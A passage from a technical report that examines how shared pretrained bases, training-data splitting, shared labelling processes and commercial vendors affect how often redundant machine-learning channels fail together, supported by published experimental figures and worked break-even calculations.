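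The variance argument applies here too, with the base taking the place of the training set. So, on average, sharing a base cannot be better than using two pretrained separately by the same process. But a second base can be very expensive, and a builder may be able to afford only one good one.

In the PACS results, starting from a pretrained base made joint failures at least five times rarer, even though both networks had the same base. Networks trained from random weights on photographs were wrong on 22.8% of new photographs and disagreed on 18.7%, so both must have failed on at least 13%. Networks that started from ImageNet weights were wrong on only 2.5%, so both can have failed on at most 2.5%.

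The benefit is doubtful on cartoons. The base lowered the error rate of photograph-trained networks from 73% to 67%, but the lower limit on their rate of joint failure rose from 51% to 57%. The true rate of joint failure could still have fallen.

Bommasani and colleagues expected models with a common base to fail the same people more often, but their results were mixed. In the image experiment, the models predicted whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. Some started from random weights, and others from CLIP, a base trained on a much larger collection of images and captions. The models trained from random weights shared the most failures, relative to their accuracy. The researchers suggest that these models learned peculiarities of the celebrity collection, which CLIP's broader training may have prevented.

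Linear probing, which leaves the base model unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on its output, produced more common failures than fine-tuning the whole network. Linear probing also produced more common failures than full fine-tuning in the language experiment, which used a model called RoBERTa. In that experiment, a method that changes less than 0.1% of the base model's parameters produced about as many common failures as full fine-tuning. The number of parameters that two channels share is therefore a poor guide to how often they will fail together.

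Neither experiment compared one shared base with two separately pretrained ones, and no such controlled comparison seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. It would involve pretraining two bases on separate halves of a collection, fine-tuning channels from the same base and from different bases, and counting the joint failures in each case. Two more recent studies provide partial evidence.

*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes nine fine-tuning runs from one base, with three seeds at each of three training-set sizes. The larger training sets contained the smaller ones. When two runs used training sets of the same size, both got 59.8% of the inputs wrong that at least one of them got wrong. If both runs err equally often, this is a shared-failure fraction of about 75%. For runs with training sets of different sizes, the fraction was about 72%. All nine runs failed on 18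 test items. Both fractions are well above one half, but there were no runs from a second base for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the overlap the shared base caused.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied models with separate bases. They compared the answers of 349 language models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with the 13% expected if they chose wrong answers at random. Having the same architecture raised the rate by 7.6 percentage points, and coming from the same company raised it by 6.6, so most of the agreement was present without either.

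This measure is 1 − d in the notation above. It describes how similar the models' mistakes are when both fail, not how often they fail together. The distinction matters because a system that compares two answers can detect a joint failure only when the wrong answers differ.

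## The price in data: networks trained on small shards

Splitting a fixed dataset leaves every channel with fewer examples. Few researchers have measured how this affects redundant channels, but several groups have split training data to protect people's privacy, to limit the damage from planted examples, or to delete records on request. They trained between three and several thousand networks per system on non-overlapping shards and combined the outputs by voting. Their results show how much accuracy each network loses and how much of that loss voting recovers.

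### Splitting for privacy and security

Networks can memorise parts of their training data, which attackers can sometimes extract. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, proposed a protection called PATE. PATE divides the private records among many "teacher" networks, so each record can influence only one of them. The teachers vote on unlabelled public images, the system adds random noise to the vote counts, and a "student" network learns from the resulting labels. If nearly all the teachers agree, no single record could have changed the answer.

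Levine and Feizi (2020) used a similar arrangement, Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), to defend against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training set. Each planted example enters only one shard, so it can change at most one vote. If 40 of 50 networks choose one answer and 10 choose another, the attacker must plant at least 15 examples to change the result.

In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) tested DPA on a much larger dataset of 1.28 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

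| Task and system | Shards | Images per shard | One network on one shard | Vote | One network on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, PATE | 250 | 240 | 83.9% | 93.2% | 99.2% |
| SVHN house numbers, PATE | 250 | 2,400 | 83.2% | 87.8% | 92.8% |
| MNIST digits, DPA | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | – |
| CIFAR-10, DPA | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | – |
| CIFAR-10, DPA | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |
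| ImageNet, DPA | 3 | 427,000 | 32.9% | 35.9% | 52.5% |
| ImageNet, DPA | 16 | 80,000 | 10.9% | 18.3% | 52.5% |

The PATE votes include the privacy noise, so a plain vote would probably do somewhat better. As a rough comparison for CIFAR-10, Jordan's networks averaged 94.4% with all the training images, though they had a different design.

Voting recovers a lot of the lost accuracy when there are hundreds of networks and their mistakes depend on which few examples each one saw. A safety system usually has two or three channels, so the ImageNet row with three shards is the most relevant. In that row, each network lost almost 20 percentage points, and voting recovered only three of them.

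Wang and Feizi also made the shard networks narrower to save computation, but this explains little of the loss. An even narrower network trained on all the images still scored 50.7%. Training length may explain more. Every network made 20 passes through its own data, so a network with a third of the images took a third as many training steps.

PATE's students did better than the teachers' vote, reaching 98.0% on MNIST and 90.7% on SVHN, because they also learned from unlabelled public images. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes a larger version that divided 65 million images of printed characters among 5,000 teachers. Its best student scored 75.5%, compared with 82.2% for a network trained directly on all the private images. The student is a single network, so deploying it in place of the teachers would remove the redundancy.

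### Splitting so that data can be deleted

A company that must remove someone's data from a trained network would normally have to retrain the network on all the remaining data. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) introduced SISA, a method that reduces this retraining by training a separate network on each shard of the data. The company then has to retrain only the network whose shard held the deleted data.

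On three simple tasks, including MNIST and SVHN, using more than 20 shards lowered accuracy by over 5 percentage points. On full-size ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell from 76.2% by an average of 18.8 points across the shard counts tested. The networks' combined vote was still consistently better than one network trained on a single shard. Experiments linked the loss of accuracy to too few examples of each class in a shard.

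*SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, still treats SISA as the representative method for exact deletion. In recent tests, SISA lost much less accuracy on some tasks. In *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026), going from 5 shards to 200 lowered accuracy from 83.3% to 81.9% on census records, from 72.0% to 70.6% on forest-cover records and from 80.7% to 78.6% on short film-review texts. More data would evidently improve those models only slightly.

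*IDSISA* (2026), a successor to SISA, reduces the number of shards that a deletion affects, from all ten to seven or eight in two of its experiments. It does not recover the lost accuracy. It scored 79.1% on film reviews before any deletions, against 79.6% for SISA, and 84.0% after the removal of 6,000 clothing images, against 85.9% for SISA.

*How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) found that SISA lowered accuracy by less than 0.7 points on three datasets. The researchers then deleted between 5% and 30% of the training examples. A single network retrained on the rest was almost as accurate as before, but SISA's accuracy fell steadily as its shards shrank. A builder whose shards are only just large enough therefore has little room to discard bad data later.

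### How fast errors grow as shards shrink

The cost of splitting depends on how much a task benefits from more data. A network's error often falls roughly as a power of the number of training examples n:

error = C × n^(−α)

Here C and α are constants for the task and the training method. If a builder divides the n examples equally among k channels, each channel trains on n/k examples and has an error of C × (n/k)^(−α). This is k^α times the error of a network trained on all n examples.

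One pair of measurements is enough to estimate α. On ImageNet, the error rate was 47.5% with all the images and 67.1% with a third of them, a ratio of 1.41. Dividing the logarithm of 1.41 by the logarithm of 3 gives α ≈ 0.31. Splitting the data into two shards would then multiply the error by about 1.24, raising it to 59%. The table applies the same calculation to other published figures, without rounding α first.

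| Task | Error, all data | Error, one shard | Shards | α | Error multiplier, k = 2 | Error multiplier, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 7.2% | 16.8% | 250 | 0.15 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| ImageNet, best guess | 47.5% | 67.1% | 3 | 0.32 | 1.24 | 1.41 |
| MNIST | 0.8% | 16.1% | 250 | 0.54 | 1.45 | 1.81 |
| ImageNet, 100 best guesses | 3.0% | 9.1% | 3 | 1.02 | 2.02 | 3.06 |

In the last row, a network is right if the correct class is among its 100 best guesses. Wang and Feizi describe the loss on this easier task as fairly marginal, because the vote of three networks scored 92.7%, compared with 97.0% for one network trained on all the data. But compared with that network, the vote had more than twice the error rate, and a single shard network had three times the error rate. A safety target limits the number of failures, so a small drop from a high accuracy can matter more than a large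 drop from a low one.

These exponents are rough. The PATE figures cover a 250-fold reduction in data, and the curve may be flatter near the full dataset, where a two-way split would fall. Wrong labels and unreadable images also set a minimum error rate that more data cannot lower. Near that minimum, α approaches zero and splitting the data raises the error rate only slightly, but both channels would share most of the remaining failures anyway.

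### Why bootstrap samples do worse

Bootstrap sampling is an older way to vary the training data between networks. Each network trains on N examples drawn at random, with replacement, from a dataset of N. The chance that a particular example is never drawn is (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37% for a large dataset. Each network therefore trains on about 63% of the distinct examples, some of them more than once.

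If the repeated examples in a bootstrap sample add nothing, the scaling rule with α = 0.32 predicts about 16% more errors for each network. The training sets also become only partly different, because each network still shares about 63% of its distinct examples with any other. Random seeds already make large neural networks differ, so bootstrapping gives up data for a kind of variety that the networks would mostly have without it.

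For this reason, *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) recommended training every network on the full dataset. Its experiments relied on random starting weights and a random order of examples, which worked well in practice. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2020 comparison by Nixon and colleagues for the finding that ensembles of networks trained on the same data are typically more accurate and better calibrated than bootstrapped ensembles.

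A later result from reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error, is similar. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) gave each member of a group of game-playing networks a random three-quarters of the group's experience, and performance fell in the games tested. The researchers could not isolate the cause, because the change also reduced the amount of data in each training step and made the members more diverse, which can itself be harmful when networks learn from one another's play.

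### The break-even point for two channels

For a two-channel system, splitting has to reduce the overlap between failures by more than it increases the failures themselves. Let p be the failure rate of a channel trained on the whole dataset. Let s_same be the shared-failure fraction of two such channels, and s_sep the fraction for two channels trained on separate halves. Then:

- both fail, same data: p × s_same
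- both fail, separate halves: 2^α × p × s_sep

Splitting reduces joint failures only if

2^α < s_same / s_sep.

Suppose that each channel trained on all the data fails on 1% of images, and that the shared-failure fraction is 54% without splitting and 48% with it, as in the CIFAR-10 comparison at equal size. Splitting then helps only if it multiplies each channel's failure rate by less than 54/48, or 1.125, which requires α below about 0.17. Without splitting, both channels fail on 0.54% of images. With the ImageNet exponent of 0.32, each channel trained on half the data fails on 1.24% of images, and both fail on 0.60%. With the MNIST exponent of 0.54, both fail on 0.70%. Splitting helps only with the SVHN exponent of 0.15, which gives 0.53%.

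In the ImageNet case, splitting the data also raises the share of images on which exactly one channel is wrong, from 0.92% to about 1.3%. The system has to resolve each of those disagreements, and if one channel breaks down, the one it falls back on is weaker.

The fractions in this example come from networks trained on 10,000 images each. The overlap may change with the amount of data, so a builder should measure s_same on networks trained on the full dataset and s_sep on networks trained on halves. The ranges that Jiang and colleagues found across many training settings imply ratios from 1.0 to about 1.4. Splitting would help for any α below 0.47 if the ratio were about 1.4, but would never help if it were 1.0. In Gottschalk and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, the ratio was only about 1.03, so the 22% increase in errors per network far outweighed the benefit of splitting.

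Before training a whole set of channels, a builder can estimate α by training just one network on a fraction of the data. Wang and Feizi suggest a similar test for setting the maximum number of shards. They divide the number of examples in the dataset by the number that a network needs to come close to the target accuracy.

### New data, pretraining and partial overlap

A builder could avoid splitting the data by collecting a second dataset of the same size from the same source. Giving each channel its own dataset would lower joint failures in the example from 0.54% to 0.48%. Training both channels on the combined data would lower them to about 0.43% with α = 0.32, if the shared-failure fraction stayed at 54%. Separate datasets are preferable under the same condition as before. But if privacy law or a contract prevents the owners from combining their data, separate training is better than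 leaving the second dataset unused.

Pretraining can greatly reduce the accuracy lost by splitting the data. In *Machine Unlearning*, networks pretrained on ImageNet lost only about 4 points on CIFAR-100 with ten shards. *SAFE* (Dukler, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) trained small add-on modules for one large pretrained network and averaged the modules' outputs. On CIFAR-100, eight modules trained on separate shards scored 84.0%, slightly better than a single module trained on all the data, which scored 83.1%. On photographs of car models, which differed more from the pretraining images, accuracy fell from 75.7% to 55.8% with eight shards and to 17.1% with 64.

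Channels can also share unlabelled images and keep only their labels separate. Levine and Feizi tested this on German traffic signs, using 50 shards. Networks trained only on their own images averaged 73.9% accuracy, while networks that also learned from the unlabelled images from all shards averaged 96.4%. Part of the gain may come from the different training method. Voting removed 59% of the errors when images were kept separate but only 20% when they were shared, which suggests that the networks with shared images had more failures in common. Their vote was still far more accurate, at 97.1% compared with 89.2%. *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (2021) applies the same idea to PATE's teachers, which suits cases where only the labels are private.

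Partial overlap is a compromise between sharing one dataset and splitting it in two. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends DPA by assigning each example to several networks. Suppose each of two channels gets three-quarters of the data, so that half of all examples go to both. With α = 0.32, each channel then makes about 10% more errors than it would with all the data. If the shared-failure fraction rises in proportion to the overlap, it would be 52%, and both channels would fail on 0.57% of images. In this example, partial overlap is better than a full split but worse than no split.

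Overlap could be more useful if the builder chose which examples to share. For instance, both channels could learn from every image of a wheelchair user, while the builder split the plentiful images of ordinary pedestrians between them. Neither channel would then lose any of the examples that are hardest to replace.

### One channel for day and one for night

The break-even calculation assumes that the data are split at random. Splitting them by source can reduce the failure correlation much further, even below zero, but the correlation can then be misleading.

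Suppose a car drives half the time by day and half by night. One channel learned only from day images and the other only from night images. Each fails on 1% of images from its own period and 20% of images from the other period. Some images are hard for both channels, so when the channel trained for the current period fails, the other channel also fails 60% of the time.

| Period | Day channel fails | Night channel fails | Both fail | Both would fail if independent |
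|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1% | 20% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Night | 20% | 1% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Whole test set | 10.5% | 10.5% | 0.6% | 1.1% |

Within each period, the two channels fail together three times as often as independent channels would, and their failure correlation is about +0.10. Over the whole test set, they fail together about half as often as independent channels would, and the correlation is about −0.05, but it is negative only because each channel does badly in the periods when the other does well.

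Suppose the builder trains both channels on all the images. Each trains on as many day images as the day channel and as many night images as the night channel, so assume that it fails on 1% of images at any hour. If the two share 54% of their failures, both fail on 0.54% of images. Their failure correlation is also about 0.54, but they fail together slightly less often than the day-and-night pair.

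The difference is much larger if one channel stops working. If a fault disables the day channel at noon, the remaining channel fails on 20% of images instead of 1%. Even when both channels work, the day-and-night pair disagrees on almost 20% of images, compared with 0.92% for the pair trained on everything. Many of those disagreements could be false alarms that make the car brake.

Dukler and colleagues found a similar but smaller loss of accuracy. They trained modules on clip art, sketches, photographs and paintings split into 64 shards. Accuracy was 67.9% when each shard contained only one style and 70.0% when shards of the same size mixed the styles. They did not report how often the modules failed together, so the experiment does not show whether separating the styles reduced the overlap between failures.

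A builder can check for this problem by calculating each channel's failure rate and the correlation between the channels' failures separately for day, night, rain and any other condition in which the channels must back each other up. Choosing data sources that each cover all of those conditions also helps. For example, one channel could train on day and night images from Munich and the other on day and night images from Phoenix, although Phoenix would still provide little snow.

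## Separate labelling: what repeated annotation of the same images shows

A builder who trains one channel on images from Munich and the other on images from Phoenix may still send both sets to the same labelling company. The company's annotators use one guide and one list of classes, and they may start from boxes drawn by a single model. If the guide, the list or the boxes are wrong about some kind of pedestrian, both channels learn the mistake, much as separate programmers repeated the faults in a shared specification.

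ImageNet shows that networks learn the biases of a labelling process. Its creators searched the web for pictures of each class, and annotators only confirmed whether that class was present. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), the training and validation images went through the same procedure. A photograph found by searching for "desktop computer" usually also shows a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which are ImageNet classes too. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) calculated that a classifier choosing at random among the classes present would match the official "desktop computer" label 29.9% of the time. Two leading networks matched it 71.1% of the time on photographs outside their training set. They had learned from their training photographs which of several correct labels the procedure tended to assign.

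### Slips, misreadings and ambiguous images

A tired annotator may click the wrong button, but a second annotator is unlikely to make the same mistake on the same image. If the labelling guide does not specify whether a pickup counts as a car or a truck, many annotators may make the same wrong choice. Other images are too dark or blurred for any guide to settle the label. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) classifies errors from lapses of attention as random and errors from an ambiguous task as systematic. For redundant channels, it also helps to separate errors caused by an unclear guide from ambiguity in the image itself, because a better guide can correct only those errors.

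Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, measured how often annotators repeat one another's mistakes. Three workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk labelled each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The three sets of labels were wrong on 17.2%, 18.1% and 17.6% of images. At least one label was wrong on 40.2% of images; if the workers had erred independently, the figure would have been 44.2%.

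These totals imply that two workers were both wrong on 4.4% to 5.5% of images on average, compared with 3.1% if their errors were independent. The failure correlation between workers was about 0.09 to 0.16, far below the 0.5 or more common between networks. Most errors in these cheap labels were probably slips. But all three workers chose the same wrong class on about 0.5% of images. If they had erred independently and picked wrong classes at random, this would have happened on 0.007% of images. Much of this agreement comes from similar classes, such as trucks and automobiles, which workers often confused.

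A majority vote among the three workers lowered the error rate to 9.0%. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, built the CIFAR-10H dataset from 511,400 judgements by 2,571 workers of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 51 per image. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports that the most common vote differed from the official label on only 0.8% of images. The extra votes may not explain the whole improvement, because the two projects used different images and Peterson and colleagues excluded workers who failed attention checks.

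In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets. They used a trained network to flag suspect labels, then asked five workers to judge each flagged example, or only a sample of the flagged examples in the two largest sets. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers supported it. By this standard, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten sets. The table shows the workers' decisions on the faulty labels in two of the sets.

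| Workers' majority view | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| The network's suggested label is right | 18 | 1,428 |
| Both labels apply | 0 | 597 |
| Neither label applies | 4 | 293 |
| No majority | 32 | 598 |
| All faulty labels | 54 (0.5%) | 2,916 (5.8%) |

The workers could not agree on labels for most of the mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, which are tiny and blurred. On ImageNet, they usually agreed on a better label, so a different process could have avoided many of those errors. Northcutt and colleagues conclude that the errors are mainly systematic.

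The method probably misses many of the faults that matter most for redundancy. It flags an image when a network's prediction differs from the label, so it can't detect a labelling mistake that the network has learned perfectly. When experts reviewed a random sample of unflagged ImageNet photographs, they found problems with 16% of the labels. This raised the estimated share of problem labels in the whole validation set to nearly 20%, including photographs for which more than one label was right.

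### Would a second process repeat the mistakes of the first?

Beyer and colleagues relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. Six networks proposed labels, and where they all agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it. For the other 24,889 photographs, five annotators judged each proposed label, seeing up to eight at once. A statistical model combined their answers, giving more weight to reliable annotators. The researchers ended up with 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs and discarded the remaining photographs. The original label was among the new ones for 90% of the photographs they kept.

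In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the same photographs from scratch, with seven trained annotators and revised class definitions. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong.

Guo compared the two relabellings, leaving out photographs about which the 2026 annotators were unsure. The 2026 relabelling rejects 11.1% of the original labels and the 2020 relabelling rejects 15.7%. They agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of photographs and disagree for the other 14%, so both reject the label on about 6.4% of photographs, since (11.1 + 15.7 − 14)/2 = 6.4. The 2020 process therefore caught about 58% of the faults found in 2026 and repeated the other 42%.

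The 42% figure is a rough estimate of how much the faults of two labelling processes overlap. It may be too high for separate processes, because the 2020 annotators always saw the original label among the options. They also did not review photographs on which the networks agreed with the original label, even though those networks had been trained on ImageNet labels. The estimate also assumes that the 2026 labels are correct. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that a mistake in one of their class definitions would affect every image of that class.

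Photographs with wrong labels also tend to be difficult. Volkov and colleagues tested four networks trained on ImageNet labels on photographs showing only one class. The networks were right on 94% to 97% of the photographs whose original label was correct, but on only 36% to 37% of those whose original label was wrong. Three general-purpose models that handle both text and images scored 77% to 81% on the first group and about 46% on the second. Accuracy fell much more for the ImageNet-trained networks, as expected if they had learned the labelling faults. But it also fell by more than 30 percentage points for the general-purpose models, so difficulty probably explains much of the drop.

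### How label faults limit redundancy

Suppose a labelling process is consistently wrong about some kind of input that makes up a fraction m of all inputs. A network that learns its labels well will fail on nearly all of these inputs. If both channels use labels from this process, they fail together on about m, however different their images, designs and random seeds are. If separate processes each have faults on a fraction m, and a fraction ω of one's faults also occur in the other, the shared part is only ωm. Then

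P(both fail) ≈ ωm + J,

where J is the rate of joint failures from all other causes and ω is 1 for shared labels.

Suppose each channel fails on 0.1% of images for reasons unrelated to labels, and the two channels share 54% of these failures, as in the CIFAR-10 comparison at equal size. J is then 0.054%. The table adds label faults that affect another 0.1% of images.

| Overlap of label faults, ω | Both fail because of labels | Both fail in total |
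|---|---|---|
| 1 (shared labels) | 0.100% | 0.154% |
| 0.4 | 0.040% | 0.094% |
| 0.1 | 0.010% | 0.064% |
| 0 | 0% | 0.054% |

Better training could reduce J to a tenth, but two channels with shared labels would still fail together on about 0.105% of images. Collecting more images does not lower this rate either if annotators label them under the same guide.

The table slightly understates joint failures for separate processes. If label faults occur on difficult images, the channel with the correct label may sometimes fail on them too. With ω = 0.4, exactly one process gives the wrong label on 0.12% of images. If the channel with the correct label fails on a fifth of these, joint failures rise by 0.024 percentage points.

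Random slips do less damage because they don't form a pattern. Suppose a training set has 500 images of wheelchair users and annotators forget to mark one in ten. The network still has 450 marked examples from which it can learn to detect wheelchair users, whereas it would have none if the labelling guide left them out. Slips also fall on different images in each channel's data, so the channels are less likely to learn the same mistake.

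Slips can still matter when a situation appears only a few times in the data, or when a network trains long enough to memorise individual wrong labels. When Beyer and colleagues trained a network ten times longer than usual on the original ImageNet labels, its accuracy on their new labels fell from 82.5% to 81.6%. After they removed suspicious training examples, longer training raised accuracy from 82.8% to 83.3%.

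Road images show how large m might be. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated two driving datasets, KITTI and Cityscapes, and two general ones. At least eleven people judged the class of each object. Missing boxes were the most common fault. KITTI gained 60% more objects, but many were tiny or in regions that the original annotators had deliberately ignored. Missing boxes for objects that were at least 40 pixels tall, and whose class at least 80% of annotators agreed on, amounted to 2.4% of the original total in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes. It is unclear how many of these were slips.

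Even the new labels missed 11.6% of visible objects in KITTI and 3.8% in Cityscapes. The eleven judgements could not correct this, because annotators judged only objects that someone had marked in an earlier step. Small and partly hidden objects are also difficult for detectors, so label faults and ordinary detector failures may often affect the same pedestrians.

### Wrong test labels

Faulty test labels can make redundancy look worse than it is. Guo found 1,892 ImageNet validation photographs, 3.8% of the total, for which none of the 66 networks in one group gave the original label. Among those with a clear result from the 2026 relabelling, the original label was wrong for 61%, and at least one network named something actually in the photograph for 71%.

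If test labels share the training labels' faults, the test will miss joint failures, so builders need test labels produced separately from both channels' training labels. The test labels must also be very accurate, because a test with 0.5% of its labels wrong cannot reliably measure a joint failure rate of 0.01%.

### Separate labels in practice

No published experiment appears to have trained redundant channels on labels from different annotators or labelling guides and counted their coincident failures. *Benchmarking a Benchmark* (2023) came close by training the same detector on two separate annotations of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. It reports average precision, a general measure of accuracy, but not how often the two detectors missed the same object.

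Cui, Huang and Abeynayake (2026), in *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision*, trained one network per annotator on texts that people interpret differently, such as possible hate speech. They compared this with training each network on labels drawn at random from all annotators. On a dataset with 670 annotators, many of whom had labelled only a few texts, the combined networks scored 0.79 with separate annotators and 0.82 with mixed labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On two other datasets, with six and eight annotators, the two methods scored almost the same. Cui and colleagues did not measure coincident failures either, and their tasks often have no single right answer.

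Builders increasingly use AI models to label data, which is another way separate teams can end up with the same faults. *JABER* (2026) describes how AI labellers can make similar errors when they share model families, training data or prompts. Running the same model again adds little independent evidence. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found strong correlation between repeated judgements of the same item in every setting it tested, though it covered only 250 items and seven models.

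Choosing models from different companies may not be enough to make their errors independent. Kim and colleagues found that the errors of more accurate language models were more strongly correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. In a task closer to labelling, Guo asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to find wrong labels in a set of difficult photographs. A human annotator found 14 wrong labels among 140 photographs, and the two models both flagged only one of them.

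These studies measured the errors of the labelling models. No study appears to have measured how often channels fail together after learning from one model's labels. Human review offers only partial protection, because people tend to accept a suggested label when they are unsure. Penquitt and colleagues found this bias in some datasets but little or none in KITTI.

### Label everything twice, or two halves once?

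Suppose a builder has 100,000 road images and each takes five minutes to label, the time Gottschalk and colleagues assumed. Labelling them all once takes about 8,300 hours. The builder could have two separate teams label half each, which takes the same total hours, or have both teams label everything, which takes twice as many. The table continues the example above with ω = 0.4. For the split, it uses the ImageNet scaling exponent of 0.32 and a shared-failure fraction of 48%.

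| Plan | Labelling hours | Each channel fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One labelling, both channels use all images | 8,300 | 0.20% | 0.154% |
| Two halves, each labelled by a separate team | 8,300 | 0.22% | 0.100% |
| Two full labellings, one for each channel | 16,700 | 0.20% | 0.094% |
| Two full labellings, merged after correcting differences | 16,700 plus review | 0.14% | 0.094% |

Without label faults, splitting the data would raise joint failures slightly, as in the earlier break-even example. With separate labelling, splitting lowers joint failures once label faults affect more than about 0.01% of images. In this example, splitting gives most of the benefit of double labelling without the extra labelling hours, although a second team still has to write its own guide and train its own annotators.

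Merging two full labellings gives about the same joint failure rate as keeping them separate if reviewers resolve every difference correctly. Merging also makes each channel more reliable and avoids disagreements caused by the two guides. If the labellings differ on a tenth of the images, reviewing those images at five minutes each adds about 830 hours. If the reviewers choose the wrong label in a tenth of the cases where one process was systematically wrong, the joint failure rate rises by about 0.012 percentage points.

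Comparing two labellings cannot reveal faults that both contain, so the 0.04% remains. Finding those faults requires a source that does not share them, such as a specialist reviewer or records of failures on the road.

A builder can save money by checking only suspicious labels. Northcutt and colleagues' flagging method often cut the number of examples needing human review by as much as 90%. Workers spent about five seconds on each flagged ImageNet photograph, compared with 67 seconds for experts. However, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, 2025) found that 18% of the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a set of road images, were missing or inaccurate, and that even the best detection methods missed up to 66% of the errors.

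Beyer and colleagues repaired ImageNet's training labels without human review. They divided the training set into ten parts and checked each part with a network trained on the other nine, then removed the roughly 10% of images whose labels did not match the networks' predictions. This improved the networks they trained afterwards. However, if annotators have left most wheelchair users unmarked, the same method could remove the few images in which someone marked them correctly.

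If the two halves of the training data are labelled separately, the builder can avoid this problem by running each channel on the other channel's training images and sending the disagreements to reviewers. A channel that has learned to detect wheelchair users could then find those the other team failed to label, without anyone labelling all the images a second time.

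## Services and language models from separate companies

A builder can get separate images, annotators, designs and engineers all at once by buying the channels from competing companies. Competitors rarely share private data or code with each other, and each has a commercial reason to succeed where the others fail. Their products are therefore the strongest natural test of how much separate teams help, although nobody controls what the companies have in common.

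*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and check software, describes different vendor names as weak evidence of independence because vendors train on overlapping public data, build on the same base models and test against the same benchmarks. Engineers also change employers and read the same research. Shared benchmarks can leave the same faults in every product, a problem that Knight and Leveson avoided by giving each student a different acceptance test.

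### Nine services from six companies

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) uses a three-year audit of commercial prediction services, which take an image, a recording or a text from a customer and return a label. The audit covered three companies for each of three tasks: Google, Microsoft and Face++ for recognizing emotions in faces; Google, Microsoft and IBM for recognizing spoken commands; and Google, Amazon and Baidu for classifying a text as positive or negative. All three services for a task processed the same examples, which came from eleven datasets across the three tasks.

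The table shows seven of the datasets. If the services failed independently, the share of inputs on which all three fail would equal the product of their error rates. The last three columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Dataset | Error rates of the three services | All three fail | Product of error rates | Ratio | All-fail share of the best service's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
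| DIGIT (spoken digits) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 12.9% | 2.7% | 5 | 59% |
| FER+ (faces) | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 6.6% | 1.6% | 4 | 42% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 3 | 32% |
| WAIMAI (takeaway reviews) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 6.5% | 0.3% | 22 | 59% |
| SHOP (shopping reviews) | 7.8%, 9.5%, 12.2% | 3.9% | 0.09% | 43 | 50% |
| FLUENT (spoken commands) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 1.0% | 0.004% | 260 | 53% |
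| AMNIST (spoken digits) | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.2% | 0.001% | 200 | 13% |

In every dataset, all three services failed together more often than the product of their individual failure rates. In the four datasets not shown, the ratio of the observed rate to this product was between 4 and 9. The ratios for FLUENT and AMNIST are rough because the published all-fail rates have only one significant digit.

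A builder who assumes that services fail independently will underestimate how often they all fail together. The better the services are, the larger the factor of underestimation, even if they share the same fraction of their failures. Suppose three services each fail on a share p of inputs, and half of each service's failures occur on inputs where all three fail. The all-fail rate is then p/2, while the product of the three failure rates is p³. The ratio of the two is 1/(2p²), which is about 6 when p is 30%, 50 when p is 10% and 5,000 when p is 1%.

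For the same reason, a high ratio does not mean that the services are especially alike. The AMNIST services have a ratio of about 200, but all three failed on only 13% of the recordings that the best one got wrong, the lowest share in the audit.

Across the eleven datasets, all three services failed in about half of the cases that the best service got wrong. In the other half, at least one competitor was right, but a system can benefit only if it can tell which one. A majority vote would correct the best service only when both competitors were right. The low share of common failures for IMDB is also less encouraging than it looks, because the weakest service was wrong on 48% of reviews in a two-way choice, and random guessing would have been right on about half of the reviews that the other two got wrong.

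### Difficulty explains part of it

Toups and colleagues tried to reproduce the shared failures with a simple version of the difficulty function. In their model, a fraction of inputs is hard for every service and the rest are easy, and the services fail independently within each group. In the best fits, roughly a quarter of the inputs were hard and had failure rates about 3.5 times the average, values they considered quite extreme.

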